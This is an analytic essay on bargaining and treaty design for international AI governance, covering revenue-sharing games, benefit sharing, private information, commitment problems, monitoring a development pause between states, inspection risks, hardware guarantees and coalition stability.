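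A deal can be efficient even if it serves only the more powerful side. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Andrew Critch (2017) considers two nations that might build a shared AI system. He notes that a system that served one nation and ignored the other would be Pareto efficient, though no two nations would agree to it. In the testing example, a period of zero months gives A a gain of 8 and B a loss of 3, and it is efficient because any change that helps B hurts A. To rule out such deals, a theory of bargaining has to include what each party would get without a deal, as Nash's does.

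Most of Critch's paper concerns parties who disagree about the future, and it shows that both can expect to gain from a deal whose terms depend on what happens. In his example, Alice and Bob will share a cake, and each values half of it at 20 and all of it at 30. A robot will look at the cake before dividing it. Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will see a red tint, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will see a green one. If they agree that Alice gets the whole cake on red and Bob gets it on green, each expects 27, rather than the 20 from splitting it.

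Governments could make the same kind of bet. Suppose A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that early tests of a model will reveal a serious danger, and B thinks the chance is 90 per cent. They could agree on 8 months of testing if the danger appears and 3 months if it doesn't. Each then expects a gain of 4.5, compared with 2.5 from a flat period of 5½ months. However, whoever runs the early tests could influence the result, and the side that loses the bet will want to get out of it. Critch also assumes that the parties already know each other's views and still disagree. If B might have seen evidence that A hasn't, A should wonder why B wants to bet.

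### How two AI companies might divide revenue

Companies that build a product together bargain over how to share the revenue, and the split affects how much revenue there is to share. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) analyzes bargaining between a generalist, which makes a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist, which adapts it to a particular field. They first negotiate the generalist's share of the revenue, and if they can't agree, both get nothing. If they agree, the generalist pays to bring the model to some level of performance, and the specialist pays to improve it further. The paper assumes that revenue equals the model's final performance.

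Each firm improves the model only until its own share of the extra revenue no longer covers the extra cost, so a firm with a small share does little work. In the version that Laufer and colleagues solve in most detail, a firm's cost grows with the square of the improvement it makes. If the specialist's improvements cost half as much as the generalist's, their formulas give these results:

| How the firms choose the share | Generalist's share of revenue | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
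|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever suits the generalist best | 67% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Equal profits | 42% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Nash solution | 38% | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Largest total profit | 33% | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 30% | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Whatever suits the specialist best | 0% | 0 | 0.50 |

A generalist that could dictate terms would still leave the specialist a third of the revenue. If it kept everything, the specialist would do nothing and the generalist's profit would be only 0.25. Both firms do worse if the generalist's share is above 67 per cent, so neither has reason to consider such a share. Below that level they are in the position Krasner describes, where one side gains only at the other's expense, and the shares given by the four compromise rules differ by up to 12 percentage points. With several specialists, some improve the model, some sell it unchanged and some stay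 out.

The model assumes that both firms know each other's costs, which is a strong assumption. It also counts only the firms' profits. Two companies could efficiently divide the revenue from a product that harms people outside the contract. Laufer and colleagues say that a full measure of social welfare would have to include consumers and other outsiders. A regulator can't assume that the public likes a contract just because both firms do.

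### Whether abundance makes sharing attractive

The examples so far divide a modest gain. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Eric Drexler argued that AI could make the gain so large that fighting over shares would be foolish. He asked his audience to imagine total resources growing a thousandfold within the period that decision-makers plan for. He measured the value of those resources on a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling is worth the same.

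His argument is easy to check with numbers. Suppose that two parties each hold half of the world's resources, and that each can settle for half of the enlarged total or try to grab 90 per cent. If a grab fails, both stay where they started. The changes in value, in natural logarithms, are:

| Growth in total resources | Equal shares | Taking 90% | Left with 10% | Chance of success needed to justify a grab |
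|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | +0.41 | +0.99 | −1.20 | 41% |
| Thousandfold | +6.91 | +7.50 | +5.30 | 92% |

With 50 per cent growth, the party that loses the contest ends up much worse off than before, and a grab is worth trying even if it is more likely to fail than succeed. With thousandfold growth, even the loser is far better off than today, and a grab makes sense only if it is almost certain to succeed. Drexler adds that a failed grab could lead to a destructive conflict, so the chance of success would have to be higher still.

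If he is right, the payoffs in a race change too. Suppose shared control in the earlier example of two governments racing were worth 9 instead of 5, and sole control were still worth 10. Racing against a restrained rival would then be the better choice only if the chance of catastrophe were below 10 per cent, rather than below 50 per cent.

Drexler made the argument again in a 2024 essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, which states its conditions more openly. One is that decision-makers must see the whole expansion as a single choice. A thousandfold increase is about 17 successive increases of 50 per cent. A government that thinks about only one of these at a time faces the top row of the table every time, unless it sees that it would also lose its share of all later growth if a grab failed.

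Concern for relative position is a harder problem. Realist scholars of international relations argue that states care about how much their rivals gain, because a richer rival may become more dangerous. Suppose each party subtracts half of the other's gain from its own. With thousandfold growth, equal shares are then worth 3.45 and a successful grab 4.85, so the chance of success needed to justify a grab falls from 92 to 71 per cent. If each subtracts all of the other's gain, equal shares are worth nothing however large the expansion, and any chance of success justifies a grab as long as failure carries no penalty.

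Drexler replies that a vast increase in absolute wealth can soften the desire for status, since the rich can remain relatively rich while everyone lives well. He concedes that the wish for power over others remains a problem. He also says that defences can be stable even when resources are unequal. Most of his argument depends on this claim, but his essay leaves the case for it largely unexplored. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assumes the opposite in a simple model, where the winner of an AI race attains a secure and dominant position. In that world the loser keeps its 10 per cent only as long as the winner allows it. Drexler's argument is strong for parties that mainly want to be rich, but much weaker for those that mainly fear being in another's power.

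### Side payments

Bargaining is easier when the parties can pay each other. In Nash's theory, they should choose the deal with the largest total gain and then use money to equalise their profits. In his example without money, Bill gives Jack a ball that is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, because Bill has no better way to compensate him. If the values were in dollars and Bill could pay Jack, Bill would keep the ball, which would raise the total gain from $17 to $18. He would then pay Jack $5, so that each gained $9.

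States rarely pay cash for a regulation, so most proposals for AI involve compensation in kind. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish between sharing the resources needed to develop AI, access to AI systems, and profits.

Compute and access to a finished model suit different bargains. Compute is valuable because the recipient can use it for almost anything, but for the same reason a rival may be reluctant to provide it. Access to a finished model is easier to withdraw. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a joint project among US allies in which users in member countries could reach the model through a central service. According to the paper, some members would want copies of the model itself, partly because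 it may run faster and more efficiently close to its users. But a member with a copy no longer needs the central service, and every extra copy gives spies another target. Recipients may dislike depending on a service that someone else can switch off, and GovAI lists technological self-determination among the usual reasons for benefit sharing.

An offer of access to AI is also worth less if people can already buy that access. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, distinguish benefits that spread through markets from those that governments or companies share on purpose. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) notes that markets have already spread some consumer AI products widely, while many countries lack the infrastructure to benefit from more advanced systems. Promising to let such a country buy a chatbot adds almost nothing to what it would have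 without an agreement, but offering data centres, finance and technical help might add more.

Profit sharing usually means a windfall commitment, a promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits from AI. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause" for companies in 2020, and *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* describes a related idea, a trust for all living people that would receive a percentage of the returns. Such a promise is cheap to make early. If a company thinks it has a 2 per cent chance of a windfall, promising one-tenth of it has an expected cost of 0.2 per cent of the windfall. A recipient who thinks the chance is 20 per cent values the same promise ten times as highly, which makes it useful to trade. But a recipient who shares the company's doubts will give up little for it, and the company will have a strong incentive to reconsider if the windfall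 arrives.

Shared benefits can also bring states into a wider agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews this idea for states behind the frontier, along with a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues that certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Both approaches widen the bargaining range, the first by making signing more attractive and the second by making refusal worse. A state that signs because of the restrictions may still be worse off than before anyone proposed them, like the exporters who accepted "voluntary" limits on steel and cars.

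### Why deals that both sides prefer still fail

Everything above assumed that the parties know each other's alternatives. Suppose instead that B needs at least 3 months of testing and knows only that A's limit lies somewhere between 3 and 8 months, with every value equally likely. B makes one final demand of *t* months. A accepts if its limit is at least *t*, which happens with probability (8 − *t*)/5, so B's expected gain is (*t* − 3)(8 − *t*)/5. B's best demand is therefore 5½ months, which A refuses half the time. In almost all of these refusals, some shorter period would have suited both governments.

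B could demand 4 months and fail only one time in five, but its expected gain would fall from 1.25 to 0.8. Asking A for its limit doesn't help much either. Suppose the two agree to split the difference between their stated limits, and A's true limit is 8 months. They would settle on 5½ months if A answered honestly but 4½ if it claimed 6, so A will understate its limit.

Letting A make the final offer solves the problem in this example. A knows that B's limit is 3 months, offers slightly more, and B accepts. This doesn't work when neither side knows the other's limit. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a buyer and a seller of a single object, neither of whom knows what it is worth to the other. They showed that in general no procedure guarantees an efficient result without an outside subsidy if both parties act in their own interest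 and are free to walk away. A procedure can reward honesty, but the rewards cost more than the gains from the trade can cover. The result applies when it is uncertain whether any deal would benefit both sides. If everyone knew that A would accept 6 months or possibly more, and that B needed 4 at most, they could settle on 5 without revealing their exact limits.

A mediator can reduce the damage by naming a fixed period that each side may only accept or refuse. Neither side can then gain by lying, but the talks fail if, for instance, the mediator names 5½ months when A would accept up to 5 and B needs only 4. In *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, McAfee (2007) found that traders lose at most half of the possible gains to private information if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. Fixed terms become less reliable as a negotiation grows. *Truthful Bilateral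 Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) shows that the impossibility returns with several units or several kinds of goods, even if someone else sets all the prices. Adding chips, audits and market access to a deal on testing therefore creates value but also gives each side more to hide.

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and some settlement should therefore always leave both sides better off. Suppose that two states dispute something worth 100, that A would win a war 60 per cent of the time, and that war would cost each of them 10. A then expects 50 from fighting and B expects 30, so both prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70. But if B thinks that A would win only 30 per cent of the time, B expects 60 from war and will leave A no more than 40, which is less than A expects from fighting. A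 could try to correct the mistake, but a weak state would make the same claims, and proving its strength might reveal the secret that makes A strong. Fearon concluded that rational states can go to war because they have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. He gave commitment problems as another main cause.

With powerful AI, the most important private information may be about intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts Fearon's later work on signalling to a state about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. This leader knows whether it would use the advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty, but the rival doesn't. If the rival fears that the leader would, it may attack first, even when the leader would have left it alone. The leader therefore wants to signal restraint, whereas the states in Fearon's games want to signal that they are ready to fight. A promise alone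 wouldn't reassure the rival, because a leader that planned to dominate it would make the same promise.

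## Writing terms that each side will keep

Even a sincere promise of restraint is worth little if the other side can foresee that the party making it will later have good reason to break it. This is a *commitment problem*, Fearon's other main cause of war, and it can arise even when neither side has any secrets.

Suppose that A and B dispute something that will yield 10 this year and 90 next year. A war would decide who gets all of it and would cost each side 10. B would win a war this year 70 per cent of the time, but A is about to finish a powerful AI system, and next year B's chance will be only 20 per cent. B expects 60 from fighting now and A expects 20, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave B 65 and A 35. But next year B would expect only 8 from a war over the remaining 90, so A would not need to offer it much more than that. Even if A let B have everything this year, B would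 end up with about 18. B therefore fights now, even though both sides would prefer the 65–35 split.

The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power cause many such failures. A court that could hold A to its promise would solve the problem, but no court can force a great power to keep its promises. Drafters therefore have to aim for a *self-enforcing agreement*, one that each party prefers to keep and stay in without an outside authority to compel it.

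### Punishing a breach in later rounds

If the parties deal with each other repeatedly, each can threaten to stop cooperating once the other cheats. Let *C* be what a party gets in each round if both comply, *T* what it gets if it cheats while the other complies, and *R* what it gets if both race. A party that cheats gets *T* once and *R* in every later round, while a party that complies gets *C* in every round.

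How these compare depends on the weight a party puts on the future, meaning the value today of one point in the next round. If the weight is *δ*, compliance is worth *C*/(1 − *δ*) in total and cheating is worth *T* + *δR*/(1 − *δ*). Compliance is at least as good when

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *R*)

With *C* = 2.5, *T* = 3.2 and *R* = 1.0, the weight must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32. A leader who is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round will have a lower weight.

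Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) also accounts for the time it takes to notice a breach. The cheat collects *T* until the other side reacts, so slow detection has the same effect as impatience. Under his formula, a party with these payoffs that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year would be deterred even if a breach went unnoticed for 11 years, because the punishment afterwards lasts for ever. That may be reasonable for tariffs, but a state that gained a decisive lead in AI during those 11 years, or during one of them, might be impossible to punish. Abraham and colleagues found the same weakness in their repeated game, which ends when artificial general intelligence arrives.

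Lopsided terms are also harder to enforce. If a hard bargainer raised its own *C* from 2.5 to 3.0 and cut the other side's to 2.0, the other side would keep the deal only if its weight on the future were at least 0.55. A party that would suffer badly without a deal will keep to worse terms. If a race were worth 0 to the disadvantaged side instead of 1, the required weight would fall to 0.38. A side with leverage can therefore get better terms that last, but only if the other side's alternative stays bad.

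Caring about the future makes agreements easier to keep, but Fearon shows that it can also make them harder to reach. In his model, two states prefer different deals, and each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. A patient state holds out longer because it expects to enjoy the better terms for longer and loses less by waiting for them. In one of his examples, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one, with both measured relative to having no deal. If both states discount the future by 10 per cent a year, the average delay can be as long as a year. If they discount it by 5 per cent, the average delay can be as long as two years.

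By the same logic, states should agree sooner on a deal that will matter for only a short time. This result depends partly on the assumption that only two deals are possible. States that can compromise between the two may settle at once, and Fearon concedes that bargaining theory gives no clear answer for that case.

He also concludes that governments have no reason to fight over a rule's wording if they think no version of it would be enforceable. They may refuse to talk, or may quickly sign something vague. Long and bitter negotiations over details are therefore a sign that the parties expect the terms to bind.

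### How long a pause could hold

The payoffs above come from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which examines how much monitoring two AI powers would need during a pause and how long both would pay for it. The leader and a follower six months behind it stop developing more capable AI for 36 months but continue their safety research. Either could secretly resume development. The *response window* is the time a party has to answer a rival's secret breach before the rival gains from it. If the follower cheats, the leader's window is the time the follower needs to catch up.

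Gan sets this at 12 months when the pause begins. That is longer than the six-month lag because the follower makes 81 per cent of its initial progress by picking up the leader's advances, and fewer of those advances remain as the gap closes.

The payoffs start from a value of 1 for survival and 4 for full control of advanced AI, of which each country gets half if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. This gives

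- 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 for mutual restraint (*C*)
- 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 for a breach that the rival doesn't answer in time (*T*)
- 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 for a mutual race (*R*)

Suppose that monitors would discover a breach at an average rate of *m* times a month. The chance that they miss it throughout a window of *w* months is e^(−*mw*). If they miss it, the cheat gets 3.2. If they find it in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheat gets 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32 per cent. This is the same fraction as in the repeated game, with the chance of discovery in place of the weight on the future. Solving for the rate gives

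*m* ≥ ln((*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*))/*w* = 0.383/*w*

With a 12-month window, monitors need a detection rate of 0.032 a month, so they would take 31 months on average to find a breach.

Both countries must also find monitoring worthwhile. Gan assumes that monitoring at rate *m* lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and cooperation yields 1.5 more than racing, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056. The rate needed for deterrence reaches this limit when the window shrinks to 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

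The window shrinks even though both sides comply. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret project that starts later has more chips to work with and catches up sooner:

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring rate needed | Value of cooperation after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
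| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A mutual race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Their preference switches at month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8. After that, the scheduled restart would come before a cheating country could catch up, so Gan's game no longer applies. If monitoring cost twice as much, the two countries would never sign.

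These dates depend on numbers that Gan chose. No evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and nobody has measured what it would cost to detect a secret AI project at a given rate. The dates also move a lot when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| A country needs one month to restart its programme | 14.8 |
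| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

The follower in the last row is still six months behind, but it relies on its own research and catches up in 4.4 months. At half the monitoring cost, the two could start an agreement.

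A government might also want more from monitoring than Gan's condition provides. At the minimum rate, a breach still succeeds 68 per cent of the time, because deterrence only requires that cheating be no better than complying on average. Few defence ministries would accept those odds just because their rival could expect no gain from cheating. Even if both countries spent their whole gain from cooperation on monitoring, a breach on the first day would still succeed 51 per cent of the time. To push that below 10 per cent, each would have to spend more than three times what it gains from the deal.

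Even after both sides have signed, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, as mutual defection is in a stag hunt, and no feasible amount of monitoring changes that.

In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, so cheating benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. Gan also finds that the threat to restart is not credible when a race is very dangerous. His underlying scenario gives a race an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a country facing that risk would rather keep waiting than join the race, even if it caught its rival cheating. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Greater danger makes both sides more eager to avoid a race, as the earlier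 models showed, but in Gan's model it also weakens the threat that deters them from starting one.

The direction of the main result is more reliable than its dates. As compute grows, a constant lead in capability gives a country less and less time to react. This matters for Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. During a five-year pause, monitoring would have to become much cheaper, or the two countries would have to limit new compute as well as training.

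### Why START is an imperfect precedent

American officials faced a similar problem with START, the treaty that cut the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and the Soviet Union. According to Gan, a 1989 US assessment separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. An AI agreement needs all three. A report that a rival has an undeclared data centre is of little use if nobody can judge how much the centre helps the rival, or if the country receiving the report needs six months to respond.

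START left the United States and Russia with thousands of warheads each, so a few hidden missiles would have changed little. Coe and Vaynman (2019) observe in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating on a ban shifts the balance of power more. A pause in frontier AI is closer to a ban, because one hidden project could be enough to overtake a rival that had stopped.

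### Inspection can endanger the country inspected

Coe and Vaynman ask why states so seldom agree to limit arms when both sides would save money. Fear of cheating alone does not explain it, because a state can remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. In their model, if inspection had no side effects, some level of it would always make a deal possible, however tempting cheating was.

Inspectors checking whether a state is complying may also learn where its defences are weak, or how to attack the site they are visiting. Coe and Vaynman therefore argue that monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires revealing more than is safe, the states cannot agree.

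Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that concealed those programmes also ran his personal security, and he lived in some of the palaces inspectors wanted to search. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons. A common alternative explanation is that he wanted Iran to think he still had them, but Coe and Vaynman cite both research that found no evidence for this and recordings in which Saddam and his officials discuss the danger from inspections.

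Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies and newspapers could count without anyone's permission. They reached no agreement on armies and air forces. Factories that made commercial aircraft could quickly switch to making bombers, so only close inspection could have verified limits, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had.

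AI resembles the aircraft more than the battleships, because the same data centre can train a forbidden model, run a chatbot or serve an army. An inspector who examines training records closely enough to rule out a breach may also learn the methods that give a company or country its lead. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add in *Dual Use Deception* that states do not want arms control to limit valuable civilian uses. Inspectors could easily check a ban on large computing clusters, but the ban would also rule out most of the clusters' useful work.

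Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the harm from exposure. Coe and Vaynman think these resources are usually trivial compared with the cost of an arms race, and that exposure is the real obstacle. If the harm to each country from exposure equaled the cost of the monitoring itself, the total burden in Gan's example would double and rule out a pause from the start.

Good design can reduce the exposure. In talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The two sides eventually agreed on more limited inspections. At a Soviet missile factory, for instance, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third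 party that reports only whether a state is complying, though both states must trust it to keep their secrets and to report what it finds. Better satellites and other remote sensors can make some inspections unnecessary. Satellites that could count missile silos helped make the SALT I agreement possible after similar talks had failed in 1964.

### What inspectors could check

Under Plan A, as Gan describes it, each country would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Training runs could take place only in audited clusters, and research would become more transparent. Each side would learn a good deal from these measures about the sites it knows of. It would discover an undeclared site only if records of chips made and sold didn't match the chips inspectors found, or if an intelligence agency noticed the site.

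A more ambitious idea is to build the check into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes AI chips with a separate guarantee processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove what the chip had been used for, or block uses the parties had forbidden. Like the sensor at the missile factory, it could in principle confirm compliance without revealing the work.

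Both countries would first have to trust the device. Commercial security chips are a doubtful starting point, because their makers rush development and buyers can seldom judge how secure the chips are. The countries would also fear a hidden back door. They could design the device together and justify every choice to each other, or each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Even then, both countries would need to trust the enclosure around the processors.

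They would also have to watch the factories. The report suggests taking apart one in every thousand finished devices. If a cheat slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. With 100 compromised devices the chance falls to about 10 per cent, and with a single device to 0.1 per cent. Sampling is therefore better at exposing a secret training project, which needs many chips, than the theft of a finished model, which may need only one. Other measures, such as cameras, sealed packaging and the random assignment of devices to customers, would have to guard against small numbers of compromised devices.

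Hardware guarantees remain a proposal. According to the report's optimistic assessment, countries could set up a basic version fairly quickly and reach a very high level of assurance with enough time. But the powerful chips already in use have no such processor, so a country could stockpile them for a secret project unless an international registry tracked them. Counting chips would also do little to detect better algorithms, which let a project do more with the same hardware. All of these methods might work well enough, but Gan's calculation depends on how many months they would take to expose a competent attempt at cheating, and no one knows that yet.

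### High compliance and shallow promises

Some scholars of international law think that enforcement gets too much attention. They have found that states generally comply with their treaties, that punishment explains little of this compliance, and that most lapses come from unclear wording, a lack of administrative capacity or changed circumstances. To reduce lapses, they recommend technical help, openness and better ways of settling disputes.

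In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept the findings but dispute the conclusion. They compare the argument to that of a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals, hears few wrong notes at the concerts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, when in fact the orchestras have switched to easier music. States also choose what they sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect to break.

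The *depth* of an agreement, or how far it makes the parties depart from what they would have done without it, matters as well as compliance. Downs and colleagues illustrate how depth is linked to enforcement with the example of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. To keep a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, each must threaten to suspend cooperation for two periods after a breach. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even a threat to end cooperation for ever can support a cut of only about 37 per cent.

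Perfect compliance with AI rules is therefore hard to interpret, because nobody can observe what companies would have done without the rules. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating this from conditions at the time of signing, or from the trend before it, but admit that such estimates are crude. Suppose that developers test their models for four months when a five-month rule takes effect. The rule appears to add one month of testing. If competition would soon have cut testing to two months, the rule actually adds three, although an observer would see only a one-month increase.

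A shallow agreement can still be worth making. It may be all that the available monitoring can support, and it may prevent things from getting worse. But the parties' compliance with a shallow rule is weak evidence that they would keep a pause.

### Duration, review and exit

Drafters have some control over how tempting a breach will be. A short duration makes a deal easier to reach, if Fearon is right, and lets it end before monitoring becomes too weak. But in Gan's simulation, a longer pause lowers the chance of catastrophe more, from 80 per cent in a race to 27 per cent with a 12-month pause and 7 per cent with a 24-month one, provided that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's programme. If it can't, the chance is still 79 per cent with a 24-month pause.

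An agreement that runs for a year at a time could combine an easier start with a longer pause, but Gan solves the game for one review at a time and doesn't model repeated renewals. Each renewal would also reopen the dispute over terms, and a party with a good alternative could threaten to let the agreement lapse. Drafters could reduce this risk by having the agreement continue unless a party objects.

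*Review dates* should come before the response window gets too short, and the standard for monitoring should tighten at each review. In Gan's example, monitors must find any breach within a year, which is good enough on the first day of his pause. By month 12 the follower can catch up in 8.6 months, so monitors could find a breach after ten months, meet the standard and still be too late.

A *trigger* defines what counts as a breach and so permits a response. It works best if it refers to things outsiders can verify, such as an undeclared cluster above a certain size, chips missing from the registry or a refused inspection. Gan assumes that every finding is true and public. Coe and Vaynman also leave out false alarms, but note that these make a deal harder to sustain because a country may be punished even though it complied. Real evidence about a data centre will often be disputed, so the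 agreement should specify who judges it and how quickly, since time spent on the dispute shortens the response window.

*Graduated responses* let the parties answer a late report or a miscounted shipment without ending the whole agreement. The penalty must still be large enough to deter violations. If monitors catch one violation in three, it has to be at least three times the violator's gain. Mild penalties do not deter a full-scale breach. In Gan's example, a country caught cheating is left with a payoff of 1.0, so a 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter it. If a softer response left it with 2.0, the chance would have to be 58 per cent, which needs more monitoring than either country would pay for. An agreement therefore has to allow a full restart after a large violation, though it can be lenient about small ones.

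A country that may have to restart must keep its chips and staff ready. Each month of restart time shortens Gan's pause by about four months. But the same readiness would help the country cheat, so it makes sense to keep idle clusters under audit and let their owner reclaim them openly when a trigger is met.

Exit clauses usually let a party leave after giving notice, which is safer than a secret breach because the others can respond at once. A party that stays in the treaty but stops the checks is harder to deal with. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts how Russia did this in 2023, when it suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, START's successor. Missile forces change slowly enough for the other side to wait and see. Under an AI agreement, the other side would have only a few months to respond, and that window would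 keep shrinking. The agreement would therefore have to treat a refusal to admit inspectors as notice to leave, and free the other party to restart.

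## Choosing who takes part

Most of the agreements discussed so far had two parties, so if one broke the deal, the other could end its own restraint and take the benefit away. Larger groups have the added problem of *free riding*, in which a state that never joins still benefits from the restraint of those that do. This matters when governments choose among a two-power deal, a *club* that reserves some benefits for its members, and a forum open to every state.

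### Why a coalition stops growing

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied treaties that no third party can enforce. His reasoning about pollution applies to any restraint that benefits outsiders. Suppose ten identical states can each hold back from developing dangerous AI. Each state that holds back loses 2.5 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. A state that held back alone would lose 1.5 overall, so none does. If all ten held back, each would gain 10 − 2.5 = 7.5.

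The states first decide whether to join a coalition, and its members then decide together whether to restrain themselves:

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (restraint would cost them 0.5 each, so they don't act) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 7.5 | no outsiders | 9 |

The smallest coalition whose members gain from taking part has three states. If one left, the other two would stop restraining themselves, and the state that left would drop from 0.5 to 0. A fourth state would get 1.5 by joining but already gets 3 outside, so it stays out. The coalition is internally stable, because no member wants to leave, and externally stable, because no outsider wants to join, in the terms that VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* takes from this literature. The ten states together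 gain 22.5, compared with 75 if all took part.

Every state would also rather be one of the seven outsiders than one of the three members, so each may wait for others to form the coalition, much as the patient states in Fearon's model hold out for the better deal.

Larger coalitions are stable when there is less to gain from cooperation. If each state lost 8.5 instead of 2.5 by restraining itself, nine states would have to join before they benefited, and none of the nine would leave. But even with all ten taking part, the total gain would be only 15.

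A treaty can include a clause that it takes effect only when enough states have joined. If all ten had to join, each would know that by refusing it would forgo a gain of 7.5, and all would sign. But if nine have signed and the tenth refuses, the nine can drop the clause, restrain themselves anyway and gain 6.5 each, while the tenth gets 9. To account for this, Barrett required punishments in one of his models to be renegotiation-proof, meaning that the parties would not all prefer to cancel a punishment when the time came to carry it out.

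Real treaties often have many more than three members. The average international environmental agreement has 25, according to *Lecture Notes 3*, from a University of Oslo course. Many of these may be shallow agreements of the kind that Downs and colleagues describe, which require so little that states have no reason to stay out. In a related theoretical result, Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, find that a coalition can be large and can grow over time if its members cooperate only partially. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point out that economists based their consensus about small coalitions on particular worked examples. The ten-state example is another of these, so its exact numbers are not a forecast.

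### Benefits for members only

A club gives states a reason to join by reserving a benefit for members, such as access to a market or to advanced chips. In the example, the fourth state loses 1.5 by joining, so the benefit must be worth at least 1.5 to draw it in. The same is true of the fifth state and the tenth, since each gives up 2.5 and gets back 1 from its own restraint.

But the value of a club usually depends on its size. Suppose each member gains 0.25 from trading with each other member. A state that joins a club of three gains only 0.75 from trade, so it stays out. A state that joins a club of six gains 1.5 and is indifferent, and every state after that prefers to join. The club could therefore settle at three members or at ten, and anyone who wants ten must first bring the membership to seven.

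The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, relied partly on trade restrictions to get states to join. Its parties agreed to stop buying these gases from states outside the treaty, and later to stop selling to them. They also restricted trade in products that contained the gases, such as refrigerators. The treaty could take effect only when at least 11 states had joined and they accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. A state that then stayed out risked losing its suppliers and customers. By 2009 every UN member had joined, and *Earth stewardship*, an article on environmental policy, attributes the protocol's success partly to the threat of lost trade. The article also describes William Nordhaus's suggestion that states do the same for climate change by giving one another trade benefits that non-members can't get.

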